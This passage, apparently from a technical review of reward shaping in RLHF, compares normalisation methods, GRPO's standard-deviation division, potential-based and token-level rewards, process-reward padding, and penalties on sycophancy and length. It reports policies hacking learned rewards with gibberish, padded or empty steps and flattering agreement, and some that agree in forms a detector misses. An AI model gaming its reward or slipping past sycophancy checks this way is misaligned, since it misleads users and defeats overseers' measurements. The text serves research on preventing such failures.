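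| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 899 |
| Unshaped reward | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Standardised (running mean and standard deviation) | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Min-max (rescaled by running minimum and maximum) | 67.0% | 1,159 |
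| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |
| Regularised reward model | 0.0% | 1,868 |
| Reward model with length separated out (ODIN) | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| Weight-averaged reward models (WARM) | 60.7% | 1,073 |

The last three methods change the reward model, and the others reshape its score. A win rate near zero means training had ruined the policy. One policy trained without reward shaping answered a request for presentation slides on chip design in aerospace with a meaningless string of technical and poetic words. Another, trained on a different dataset, described Caribbean holidays at length when asked to compare their price with the price of a trip to Las Vegas.

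Clipping failed, so bounding the reward is not enough by itself. A likely reason is that the cap rose with the running mean as the policy found higher-scoring text. A fixed cap worked better. In a separate two-epoch test without the sigmoid, lowering the maximum reward improved the win rate, and so did raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1.

### How much of the benefit comes from scale?

At any point in training, min-max scaling is a linear transformation that subtracts one number from the score and divides the result by another. This is equivalent to raising β. If the scores had a range of 20 points, for example, it would turn a β of 0.005 into 0.1. Yet min-max scaling achieved most of PAR's improvement. Standardising is also linear, but it raises the effective β much less because it divides by the standard deviation, which is much smaller than the full range.

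The comparison used a KL coefficient (β) of 0.005 for every method, so it doesn't show whether PAR would beat an unshaped reward with a well-chosen β. It may also have been unfair to the log-sigmoid, for which Wang and colleagues had used larger values, roughly 0.02 to 0.14. For raw helpfulness scores they had used 0.09 to 0.29, because a steeper reward needs a larger β to reach the same KL divergence.

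A coefficient of 0.005 is also far too small for the sigmoid to protect the optimal policy. In the three-response example, garbage would get almost all the probability. PAR must therefore have helped by changing the course of training, either by slowing the policy's approach to the optimum or by keeping the critic stable.

Some evidence suggests a benefit beyond scale. When Fu and colleagues extended training to two epochs, win rates fell for min-max scaling and the weight-averaged reward models but stayed fairly stable for PAR. Centred curves did better than uncentred ones, and a single reference response worked about as well as ten. With a sigmoid shifted three points to the right, the policy learned slowly at first and later hacked the reward. The reward model's estimated preference also tracked the judge's win rate only up to about 0.8, a score 1.4 points above the reference. The sigmoid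 reduces the incentive to go further, but only gradually, since its slope at 0.8 is still 64 percent of its maximum.

These win rates come from the end of the epoch, when the unshaped policy had already collapsed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little for the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, which gives the engineer more time to stop training. Someone who evaluates checkpoints often and stops an unshaped run early would gain much less from PAR than the table suggests.

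They repeated the comparison between PAR and the unshaped reward on the HH-RLHF dataset with four base models. Under PPO, Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B eventually collapsed with the unshaped reward, and Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero. Both stayed stable with PAR, and Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either reward. To check the language-model judge used on this dataset, two of the researchers compared the responses in 200 pairs from the Gemma2-2B run that used PAR. One preferred the trained policy in 70.0 percent of pairs and the other in 71.5 percent, close to the judge's 68.5 percent. They agreed on 78 percent of the pairs, a kappa of 0.527, which is moderate agreement after allowing for chance. This supports the judge's overall win rate for PAR, but the annotators did not compare PAR with any other method.

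PAR made less difference under GRPO. For Llama, the win rate with the unshaped reward fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 late in training, while with PAR it ended near 0.62. For Qwen, the win rate ended slightly higher with the unshaped reward (0.84) than with PAR (0.81). Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR works largely by stabilising the critic, which GRPO does not have.

Another possible explanation is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can undo almost all of a sigmoid's compression. For example, a group might contain one response that agrees with the user, three that correct the user, and one garbage response scored 10. After GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, the garbage response has an advantage of 2.00, or 1.94 if a sigmoid transforms the scores first.

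### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Dividing by the group's standard deviation itself rescales the scores, by a different factor for each prompt. Multiplying every score by a constant no longer has any effect, because the standard deviation changes by the same factor. The effective KL coefficient for each prompt becomes roughly β times the standard deviation of its scores, so the KL constraint is weakest on prompts where the reward model gives the responses almost equal scores.

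*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two groups of four images. Scores of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 produce advantages of −1.342, −0.447, 0.447 and 1.342. Scores of 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369 produce the same advantages, although the gaps between them are a tenth of the size and may be only noise.

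Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation does harm by giving too much weight to uninformative prompts, though it doesn't change the proportions of signal and noise within a group. Suppose the reward model's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of two prompts, while the true quality of the responses has a standard deviation of 1 on the first prompt and only 0.05 on the second. If GRPO only subtracts the mean, noise makes up 2 percent of the total variance in the advantages. If it also divides by the standard deviation, both prompts count equally and noise makes up 40 percent.

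*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the division directly by training Llama 3.1 8B with and without it, using 10,000 user prompts and a Bradley-Terry reward model. Omitting the division raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7 to 52.6 percent and the win rate on a creative-writing test from 61.1 to 68.1 percent. With two other rewards, which multiplied quality by a measure of diversity, omitting it improved the AlpacaEval result both times but the creative-writing result only once. The compared runs differed only in the division, so these results are evidence about shaping itself.

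### Why magnified bias is worse than magnified noise

Random noise favours different features on different prompts, so much of it cancels out over many updates, whereas a bias favours the same features every time.

Suppose that four answers to an easy question are equally good, but the reward model gives 0.01 extra to the two that flatter the user. The advantages would be ±0.005 without the division and would hardly matter, but the division raises them to ±1, as large as a two-point difference in reward would produce without it. As a policy improves, more of its prompts may become like this one, where the answers no longer differ in quality but the reward model's bias remains.

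The division can reverse the overall direction of training. If flattery lowers the reward by 2 points on one prompt and raises it by 0.01 on each of three others, the raw gaps push training strongly against flattery. After the division, each prompt counts equally, so the three that favour flattery outweigh the one that doesn't. This follows from the formula, but Li and colleagues did not measure whether any particular bias grew. Their improvement in AlpacaEval win rates was about as large without the length adjustment, so a change in length bias probably doesn't explain it.

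In some settings, the division turns pure noise into a systematic error. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of partly random events. The reward was the log of the probability that the model had assigned to the actual outcome. Suppose an event has an 80 percent chance of occurring, and a group contains equal numbers of predictions of 80 and 90 percent. The reward for predicting 90 percent is 0.12 higher than for predicting 80 percent when the event occurs, and 0.69 lower when it does not. On average, the accurate prediction gets 0.04 more. But dividing by the group's standard deviation makes both gaps the same size, so the overconfident prediction gets more on average, because its reward is higher four times in five.

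The experiments showed the same effect. In predictions about the results of gene-editing experiments, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. On synthetic data, the figures were 0.239 and 0.002. The accuracy of the yes-or-no predictions hardly changed, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the problem. This exact mechanism does not apply to a fixed reward model, which always gives the same response the same score, but the result shows that zero-mean noise can become a bias when the divisor depends on the noise.

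### When the division is harmless, and what can replace it

Dividing by the standard deviation does little harm when rewards are reliable and well spread out. Li and colleagues found that it made no real difference in mathematics, where correct answers earned 1 and incorrect answers earned 0. Such rewards also limit how much the division can magnify the gaps between answers. In a group of eight, if all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. Otherwise the standard deviation is at least 0.33, compared with 0.5 for an even split, so gaps grow at most about 1.5 times as much as in an evenly split group. Reward-model scores have no such limit, because the gaps between them can be arbitrarily small.

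Even with checkable answers, dividing by the standard deviation can destabilise training if nearly all rewards in a large batch are the same. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch. On easy problems, the rewards soon became nearly identical, so the divisor became very small and the resulting large updates destabilised training. Removing the division helped on these problems but made little difference on hard ones, where the rewards stayed varied. In a further comparison, they subtracted each group's mean and found that dividing by the batch's standard deviation gave better results than dividing by the group's. They recommend this combination. It prevents a single uninformative prompt from having an outsized effect, but their results on easy problems suggest that it is less safe when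 most of the batch is uninformative.

Another solution is to multiply by a fixed number. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, train on a reward between 0 and 1 that combines language models' judgements with automatic checks. They subtract the group's mean and multiply the result by 6, which is equivalent to dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.17 for every prompt. Small gaps between rewards then stay small, and updates are typically similar in size to those in standard GRPO.

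Engineers can also discard prompts on which the rewards barely vary. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that solved puzzles, navigation tasks and mathematics problems, without a learned reward model. Average success rose by 6.9 percentage points under PPO and 3.7 under GRPO, but by only 0.8 under Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits division by the standard deviation. The advantage disappeared in a very random version of one navigation task, because a large variance no longer indicated a useful difference between attempts. A learned reward model could cause a similar problem. If it gave a single garbage response a score of 10, the rewards for that prompt would have a very high variance, and the filter would keep the prompt.

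Sun and colleagues go further and give more weight to rewards far from the group's mean. They raise the distance between each response's reward and that mean to a power above 1, keep its sign, and normalise over the batch. On a test of how well images match their prompts, a large image model scored 0.67 when trained this way and 0.54 when trained with the standard method. The two methods differed in both the power and the normalisation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

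Sun and colleagues regard large advantages as the safest to learn from and small ones as mostly noise, whereas Fu and colleagues regard very high scores as the least trustworthy. Emphasising large gaps should help if most of the reward model's errors are small and random, but it would do harm if there is a tail error. In the group of five above, for example, the garbage response is 7.1 points above the mean and the agreeing response is 1.4 below it, a ratio of about 5. Squaring the distances increases that ratio to 26.

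## Adding rewards for single steps or tokens

Engineers add rewards for single tokens or steps to supplement the one score that standard RLHF gives at the end of a response. Added rewards of one form cancel out by the end of the response and leave the optimal policy unchanged. Others can accumulate, and the policy may learn to collect them without answering better.

### The potential-based theorem

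Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the form that cancels out. Let s be the current state, which in text generation is the prompt plus everything the policy has written so far. A potential function Φ assigns a number to each state, usually a guess at how promising it is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

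where γ is the discount factor, which RLHF usually sets to 1. The theorem says that adding F to the original reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

To prove it, we add up the extra rewards over a response of T moves, with discounting. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign, when the policy enters the state, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Only the two ends remain:

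F₀ + γF₁ + … + γ^(T−1)·F_(T−1) = γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the finished response has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt. This shifts every policy's expected return on that prompt by the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

For example, suppose γ is 1 and the prompt has a potential of 0.4. The potential is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8 after the first three steps. The fourth step finishes the response, which scores 1, and the potential drops to zero. The rewards for the four steps are 0.2, −0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 0.6. Any other response to this prompt that scores 1 would also earn 0.6 in total, whatever its potentials were along the way.

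*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the final potential has to be zero because each potential is removed on the next move, and a finished response has no next move. A non-zero final potential acts as a bonus for ending in certain states. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes a method that deliberately keeps this bonus, giving up the guarantee for faster learning.

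The simplest version of the theorem also assumes a fixed potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a later result that allows the potential to change during training. The added rewards still cancel as long as the value added on entering a state equals the value subtracted on leaving it.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that potential-based rewards are the only added transition rewards that are safe in every environment, apart from a positive rescaling of the original reward. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that were not potential-based. An agent that earns a point for each step towards a goal and loses nothing for stepping away can earn unlimited points by walking back and forth. With a potential-based reward, it would lose the point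 whenever it retreated.

### What the theorem protects in RLHF

By the theorem, potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy for the reward already being maximised, which in RLHF is the learned reward, including its errors. In the earlier example, the reward model overrated a long answer by 0.5, and the optimal policy gave that answer 97 percent of the time at β = 0.1. After any potential-based shaping, the figure would still be 97 percent. The KL penalty doesn't change this, because shaping lowers the penalised objective by the same amount for every policy.

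Potential-based shaping therefore neither fixes nor enlarges the reward model's errors at convergence. An engineer who knew about the length bias could give long drafts a low potential, but the resulting penalty would cancel out by the end of the response. A correction only works if it remains in the response's total reward, so it cannot be potential-based. The same cancellation makes a bad potential fairly harmless in the long run, even if it comes from a process reward model with its own biases.

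Shaping can make a difference in real training, which stops well before convergence. Potential-based shaping lowers the expected return by Φ(s) both before and after the policy chooses a token, so the advantages would not change if the critic were perfectly accurate. But real critics start out inaccurate. With shaping, the critic has to predict the difference between the final score and the current potential, so a good potential leaves it less to learn than it would have without shaping, while a poor one leaves it more.

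If shaping makes a policy learn a flawed reward faster, the policy also learns to exploit the flaws faster. After 1,000 updates, a shaped run may be more overoptimised than an unshaped one, even though both are heading for the same policy. A potential can also lead the policy to rare, overrated responses that an unshaped run would never have sampled. A fair test should therefore compare runs at equal KL divergence as well as at equal numbers of updates, and judge them by something other than the reward model's score.

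None of this applies when the algorithm treats the whole response as a single action, as best-of-N does and as GRPO does when it receives one score per response. Only the total of the added rewards then matters, and that total is −Φ(s₀), which is constant for each prompt and so has no effect. If adding a shaping term to the whole-response score changes the policy GRPO learns, the term was not potential-based in the sense the theorem requires.

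### Spreading the final score over tokens

Several methods derive token rewards from an ordinary reward model, without new labels. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces attention-based credit (ABC), which uses the attention weights in the reward model's last layer. These weights determine how much each token contributes to the representation used to compute the score. ABC scales them to add up to 1 and gives each token the corresponding share of the final score. If a response scores 2, a token with 30 percent of the attention earns 0.6.

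Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SCAR* that attention doesn't reliably show which tokens caused the score, and that it can never give a negative reward to a token in a high-scoring response. They use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. The method blanks out parts of the response, scores what remains with the reward model, and gives each part a reward equal to its average effect on the score over all the orders in which the parts could be added. Computing this exactly takes 2^N scores for N parts, so they approximate it and often treat phrases or sentences as the parts. On a summarisation task, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with single tokens and 7 with phrases.

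*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the simplest rule. It scores the response after every token and rewards each token with the resulting change in score. These rewards add up to the score of the finished response minus the score of the prompt alone.

All three papers claim to preserve the optimal policy, but only RED meets the conditions of the theorem. Its potential is the reward model's score for an unfinished response and zero for a finished one. Reward models train on complete responses, so they may score unfinished ones inaccurately, but these errors cancel. Li and colleagues added random noise to the token rewards while keeping the total fixed, and training still beat PPO with a single final reward.

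The published proof for ABC defines the potential as the final score multiplied by the share of attention on the tokens so far. This potential is not zero at the end, and it is not a function of the state, because the same half-written response would have different potentials depending on how it ended. The optimum still doesn't change, because in the versions of ABC and SCAR that the two groups trained, the token rewards for each response add up to its original score. Without discounting, every policy therefore has the same expected total reward as before. Cao and colleagues rely on this in their proof for SCAR.

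PPO may miss this optimum even when the totals are equal. It credits a token only with rewards that arrive with it or after it. Leaving out earlier rewards is harmless if later tokens cannot affect them, but in ABC and SCAR later tokens can. Suppose a response needs one more word. Option A would give a final score of 1.0 and put 10 percent of the attention on the last word. Option B would give a score of 0.8 and put 50 percent there. ABC credits the last word with 0.1 under option A and 0.4 under option B, so PPO reinforces the worse response. SCAR can produce the same reversal, because a phrase's Shapley value depends partly on the phrase's score when the rest of the response is blanked out.

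The same arithmetic can create a length bias that the reward model does not have. Suppose training divides a score of 1 equally among all tokens, and the policy has written 10. If it stops with one more token, that token gets 1/11. If it writes 10 more and the score stays the same, the decision to continue gets credit for 10/20. Continuing therefore looks better than stopping when scores are positive. ABC has a similar tendency whenever extra text draws attention towards later tokens. Mixing in the original end-of-response reward, as both groups did in some runs, weakens these effects but does not remove them. The published comparisons do not measure these effects separately, so their size in practice is unknown.

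### Higher reward, with mixed gains in quality

The experiments on these methods test shaping directly by comparing runs with and without it. The clearest result is faster learning. When Chan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, ABC matched ordinary RLHF's best reward in fewer than half the steps. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter assistant, the average reward was 6.55 with ABC and 5.78 without it, and AlpacaEval 2.0's automatic judge preferred the ABC model's answers 69 percent of the time. But dividing the score equally among the tokens gave an average reward of 6.44, so most of the gain in reward came from spreading the score across tokens rather than from identifying which tokens mattered.

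They warn that a method that optimises the reward model's score better could also overfit to the reward model more. They saw no sign of this in their runs but did not study it closely.

SCAR seems to have raised reward much more than quality on one task, summarization. The average reward was 4.35 with SCAR and 1.60 with ordinary RLHF. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap of 2.75 corresponds to a 94 percent preference for the SCAR summaries, but Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred them only 61 percent of the time. Applying the formula to averages is rough, and a different judge may have different standards, but the discrepancy is large enough to suggest that much of the extra reward did not reflect better summaries. On instruction following, the gap in reward was 0.38, which corresponds to a 59 percent preference for SCAR, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred its responses 56 percent of the time.

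The results for RED are similarly split between models. Li and colleagues trained three base models on a question-answering dataset and had GPT-4 compare each trained model with its version before reinforcement learning. The margin below is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

| Base model | Reward, PPO | Reward, PPO with RED | GPT-4 margin, PPO | GPT-4 margin, PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
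| LLaMA 7B | 1.46 | 3.48 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.97 | 5.63 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.16 | 4.50 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

RED raised the reward every time, but it improved the judged margin substantially only for the weakest base model. In the same study, ABC earned a lower reward than plain PPO on both base models it was tested on.

Another of their experiments shows how much shaping can change the result of a finite training run. They trained LLaMA 7B to maximise an equally weighted combination of helpfulness and harmlessness scores, using RLOO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. Adding RED raised the helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27 but lowered the share of safe responses from 44 to 37 percent. The harm score rose by more than the helpfulness score, so the combined score fell.

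Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, combined several ways of attributing the score to tokens and searched for the mixture with the highest reward on validation prompts. This search optimizes for the learned reward a second time, in addition to the policy's training. On the UltraFeedback dataset, one mixture raised the average score from 4.35 to 4.48 but lowered the length-controlled win rate from 57.6 to 51.1 percent. Another reached a score of 4.51 and a win rate of 64.8 percent. Small differences in reward therefore did not reliably show which mixture gave better answers.

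### When step rewards add up

Process reward models introduce a different problem because their step rewards do not cancel when summed. The step scores usually lie between 0 and 1, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) formulates the standard objective as the expected sum of the step rewards.

Suppose a process reward model gives 0.9 to every plausible step. The table compares a five-step solution, the same solution padded to 20 steps, and a five-step solution with one wrong step that scores 0.2. The potential-based row uses the score after each step as the potential, with 0.5 for the prompt and zero at the end.

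| How the step scores combine | 5 plausible steps | 20 steps, 15 of them padding | 5 steps, one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 18.0 | 3.8 |
| Potential-based | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

When step rewards are summed, padding quadruples the reward, and one more padded step adds more than one wrong step takes away. The potential-based total doesn't grow with length, but it doesn't penalise the wrong step either, so a separate reward for the final answer has to do that. Taking the minimum of the step rewards penalises the wrong step and doesn't reward padding.

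Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, documented this kind of padding in early experiments. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with PPO, rewarding correct final answers and, in some runs, adding the summed scores of a process reward model. On the MATH benchmark, the model solved 24.9 percent of problems before training and 30.6 percent after training with the correctness reward alone. With the process rewards added, accuracy was 11.2 percent after one pass through the data and fell further after that.

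The policy had learned to write long strings of very short steps, some just a single word or an emoji. One response to a question about a number sequence earned a total reward of 146. The reward model gave some of the emptiest steps low scores, between 0.12 and 0.20, but any positive score adds to the sum, so the policy gained reward even from steps that the model correctly rated as poor. A correct answer was worth 5 points, less than six padded steps at 0.9 each. The KL penalty probably did little to prevent this, because language models readily continue a repetition once it has started.

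Simple adjustments for length did not solve the problem. Averaging the step scores or subtracting a penalty for each step could still give a correct solution padded with repetitions a higher reward than the original. Standardising the scores delayed the fall in accuracy: it was 29.7 percent after two passes and 12.4 percent after five.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. One, called Clip, subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero. With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0, and one that scores 0.2 gets −0.6. Extra steps therefore can't raise the total, and any that score below the threshold lower it.

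Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except for the last two steps. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the reward for a correct answer. These differences also telescope, but in the opposite direction from potential-based shaping, which rewards an improvement from one step to the next. The return from any step before the last is that step's own score plus the reward for correctness, so the total for a solution is the first step's score plus the reward for correctness, however long the solution is.

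Delta therefore bounds the total but doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. PPO still favours steps that the process reward model scores highly, including those the model overrates. If repeating an earlier line scores 0.95 and attempting the next line of the proof scores 0.90, the policy has a small incentive to repeat itself, and the reward for a correct answer has to outweigh that incentive.

Both remedies stopped the collapse, but the process rewards added very little accuracy in these runs. The small Qwen2 model reached 30.3 percent accuracy with Clip, 30.7 with Delta and 31.4 with both, compared with 30.6 when trained on correctness alone. On MATH, across six models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using both remedies changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points relative to the same baseline.

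### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum of step scores with the minimum. People who use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions commonly rank each solution by its lowest step score, and the researchers wanted to train for the same objective. Their method, PURE, multiplies each step's score by a weight close to 1 for the worst step and close to 0 for the others. Every step up to and including the worst one then gets a return roughly equal to the lowest score, and later steps get roughly zero. Unlike potential-based shaping, this rule changes which policy is optimal, by design.

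One study used a process reward model, trained on human judgements of individual steps, to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. When the step scores were summed, training collapsed by training step 25. By training step 80, the average over five benchmarks had fallen to about 30 percent, below the 39.5 percent that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored before training. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. Using the minimum step score instead kept training stable for more than 200 training steps. Because the reward model was the same and only the way of combining scores differed, this is fairly strong evidence that summation caused the early collapse.

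On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best checkpoint trained with the minimum alone averaged 49.3 percent, compared with 48.3 percent for training on checked answers alone. Training with the minimum reached the same accuracy in about 30 percent of the steps. Combining the minimum with checked answers for a tenth of the problems gave 53.3 percent. This was 5 points better than checked answers alone, but 4.5 of those points came from AMC23, a benchmark with only 40 problems. On the two other base models, the advantage was 3.8 and 2.7 points.

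Reward hacking started later with the minimum, but it still occurred. In every run that relied only on the process reward model, the policy eventually found another exploit. In the run described, this happened at step 270, when the policy wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening remark scored well even when it was the entire response.

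Taking the minimum may have encouraged this, because every extra step is another chance to receive a low score. If the reward model wrongly marks down 5 percent of good steps at random, a correct five-step solution has no steps marked down 77 percent of the time, but a correct 20-step solution only 36 percent of the time. The minimum therefore puts some pressure on the policy to write fewer steps, whereas summation rewards extra ones.

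Details elsewhere in the algorithm could also bring the problem back. Subtracting a baseline calculated per step instead of per token took more reward from solutions with more steps, so the policy learned to put everything into one very long step. Checking answers prevented the empty responses, but in a run with doubled process rewards, the policy began to produce long, repetitive responses that the answer checker marked as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. The process reward model had not learned to penalise such repetition because its training data contained no examples of it.

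### A learned shaping function

Engineers can train a network to produce the added reward instead of designing it by hand. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) introduces MeRLa, a small network that takes a prompt and a complete response and outputs a shaping value. MeRLa learns from preferred and rejected responses on 64 auxiliary tasks. During reinforcement learning, its weights stay fixed, and its output is multiplied by 0.3 and added to the reward model's score.

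Chu claims that this preserves the optimal policy because the shaping value is a sum of potential differences, one for each token. With γ = 1, the sum is the potential of the finished response minus the potential of the prompt. Chu correctly notes that only the initial and final states matter, but wrongly concludes that the total does not depend on the policy. The final state is the response that the policy wrote, and Chu does not set the potential of that state to zero.

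Without the condition that the final potential is zero, any bonus for any feature of a response would count as potential-based, because every unfinished response could have a potential of zero and every finished one a potential equal to its bonus. Chu measures how far the learned function is from the potential-based form and finds a very small error of 0.0034, but even a perfect fit would not show that the optimum is unchanged. If the final potential had been zero, the shaping would have reduced to a constant for each prompt, and GRPO would have removed it. The large improvements that Chu found with GRPO are therefore a sign that the shaping changed the objective.

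MeRLa is better understood as a second reward model. Its main training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to the combined score, so it learns to correct the first reward model's errors on the auxiliary preference pairs. This could reduce a bias if the pairs contain evidence against it, or add bias if the pairs share it. The KL penalty in the experiments was weak enough for small errors to matter. With β at 0.004 and a shaping weight of 0.3, a difference of 0.01 between the shaping values of two responses multiplies their relative odds in the optimal policy by 2.1.

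In experiments with Llama 3 8B, MeRLa raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 84.3 to 90.8 percent with GRPO and from 78.6 to 85.2 percent with PPO. It also raised accuracy on MATH from 44.5 to 53.4 percent with GRPO. The gains on AlpacaEval were smaller when the original reward was better, at 4.2 points with a process reward model and 3.5 points with a group of five reward models.

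These comparisons show that adding the learned function helped, but the theorem cannot explain why. The simplest explanation is the extra preference training. Chu could have tested this by training the original reward model on the same auxiliary pairs. Chu also concludes that the policies did not hack the reward, citing their more varied wording and higher GPT-4 ratings for honesty and safety. Those measures would not detect any bias that GPT-4 shares with the reward.

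## Penalising a known bias in the reward

An engineer who knows that the reward model overrates long or agreeable answers needs a separate correction, because capping the score protects mainly against rare, extreme errors and potential-based step rewards do not change the optimal policy. The most direct correction subtracts a penalty from the score, such as a fixed amount for every 100 tokens. Another changes the reward model so that the overrated feature affects the score less. ODIN (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains the reward model to score length and quality separately, and policy training uses only the quality score. It was one of the methods that failed in Fu and colleagues' comparison.

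### The smallest penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out how large a penalty on agreement has to be to stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the notation of their covariance test, p is the reference policy's rate of agreement, and W₁ and W₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting responses. Subtracting λ from the score of every agreeing response multiplies its weight by exp(−λ/β), so the rate of agreement after training is

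p·W₁·exp(−λ/β) / (p·W₁·exp(−λ/β) + (1 − p)·W₀)

This equals p when W₁·exp(−λ/β) = W₀, which gives

λ = β · log(W₁/W₀)

If W₁ is smaller than W₀, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero.

In the running example, agreement scores 1.5 and correction scores 1.0. The penalty is therefore β × (1.5/β − 1.0/β) = 0.5, whatever the value of β. This cancels the gap between the scores, so agreement stays at 30 percent. The same calculation gives 0.5 for the long and short answers in the first section, slightly more than the 0.4 used there.

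The penalty depends on β when scores vary among the agreeing responses. In the earlier example, where one agreeing response in 100 scores far above the rest, no penalty is needed at β = 1, but the formula gives a penalty of 0.15 at β = 0.3 and 1.04 at β = 0.1. An engineer who changes β or rescales the reward therefore has to recalculate the penalty.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that agree no more often than the reference policy, the one produced by this flat penalty on agreement has the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary trained policy. The KL divergence between two policies has two parts, one from their different rates of agreement and one from differences within the groups of agreeing and correcting responses. A flat penalty changes every agreeing response's weight by the same factor, so the second part is zero.

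The penalty does not correct errors within a group. In the example with rare high scores, at β = 0.1, it brings agreement back to 30 percent, but nearly all the agreeing responses are now of the one overrated kind, which made up only 0.3 percent of the reference policy's output. The penalty also aims only to prevent sycophancy from increasing, so a policy that was sycophantic before training stays equally sycophantic.

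Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt requires sampling many responses, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false claim, chosen so that average agreement does not rise. This penalty will be too large for some prompts and too small for others. They did not train a policy with either type of penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting an agreement signal from the score.

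### When the detector misses some agreement

The penalty for agreeing with the user should apply only when the user is wrong. Otherwise training would also discourage agreement with users who are right. To detect agreement, Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model as a judge, training a small classifier, or reading agreement from the model's internal activations. They warn that all three methods make mistakes that the policy can learn to exploit.

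Even a fairly good detector can fail under strong optimisation. Suppose that in the running example it misses one agreeing response in ten, so the 0.5 penalty applies only to the other nine. At β = 1, agreement is 31 percent, very close to the target. At β = 0.1, it reaches 87 percent, mostly in forms the detector misses. An engineer who used the same detector to measure sycophancy would see the measured rate fall from 27 to 5 percent.

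### Removing a direction from the reward model

A reward model first converts a response into a long list of numbers, called activations, and its final layer usually computes the score as a weighted sum of them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, edit the activations just before this last step. They collect responses that have a feature and matching responses that lack it, average the activations of each group, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction p. They then remove the part of each response's activations h that lies along p:

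h_new = h − (p·h)p

If w is the final layer's weights, the edit changes the score by −(w·p)(p·h). It therefore works like a penalty, in which p·h measures how strongly the response shows the feature and w·p measures how much the reward model rewards it. The engineer doesn't have to choose the size of the penalty. If the reward model lowers scores for the feature, the edit adds points instead.

Fein and colleagues tested this on five reward models, four recent and one older model based on DeBERTa. To measure length bias, they took school mathematics problems and compared a wrong answer with two versions of the same correct answer, one about 170 words long and the other about 480. An unbiased reward model would choose the correct answer equally often in both comparisons. The DeBERTa model chose the correct answer more often when it was longer. Several of the newer models chose it less often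 when it was longer, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for length bias when curating the training data.

Removing the length direction narrowed the gap in both cases without lowering accuracy on the shorter answers. It also reduced the correlation between length and the DeBERTa model's score from 0.61 to 0.07 on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models.

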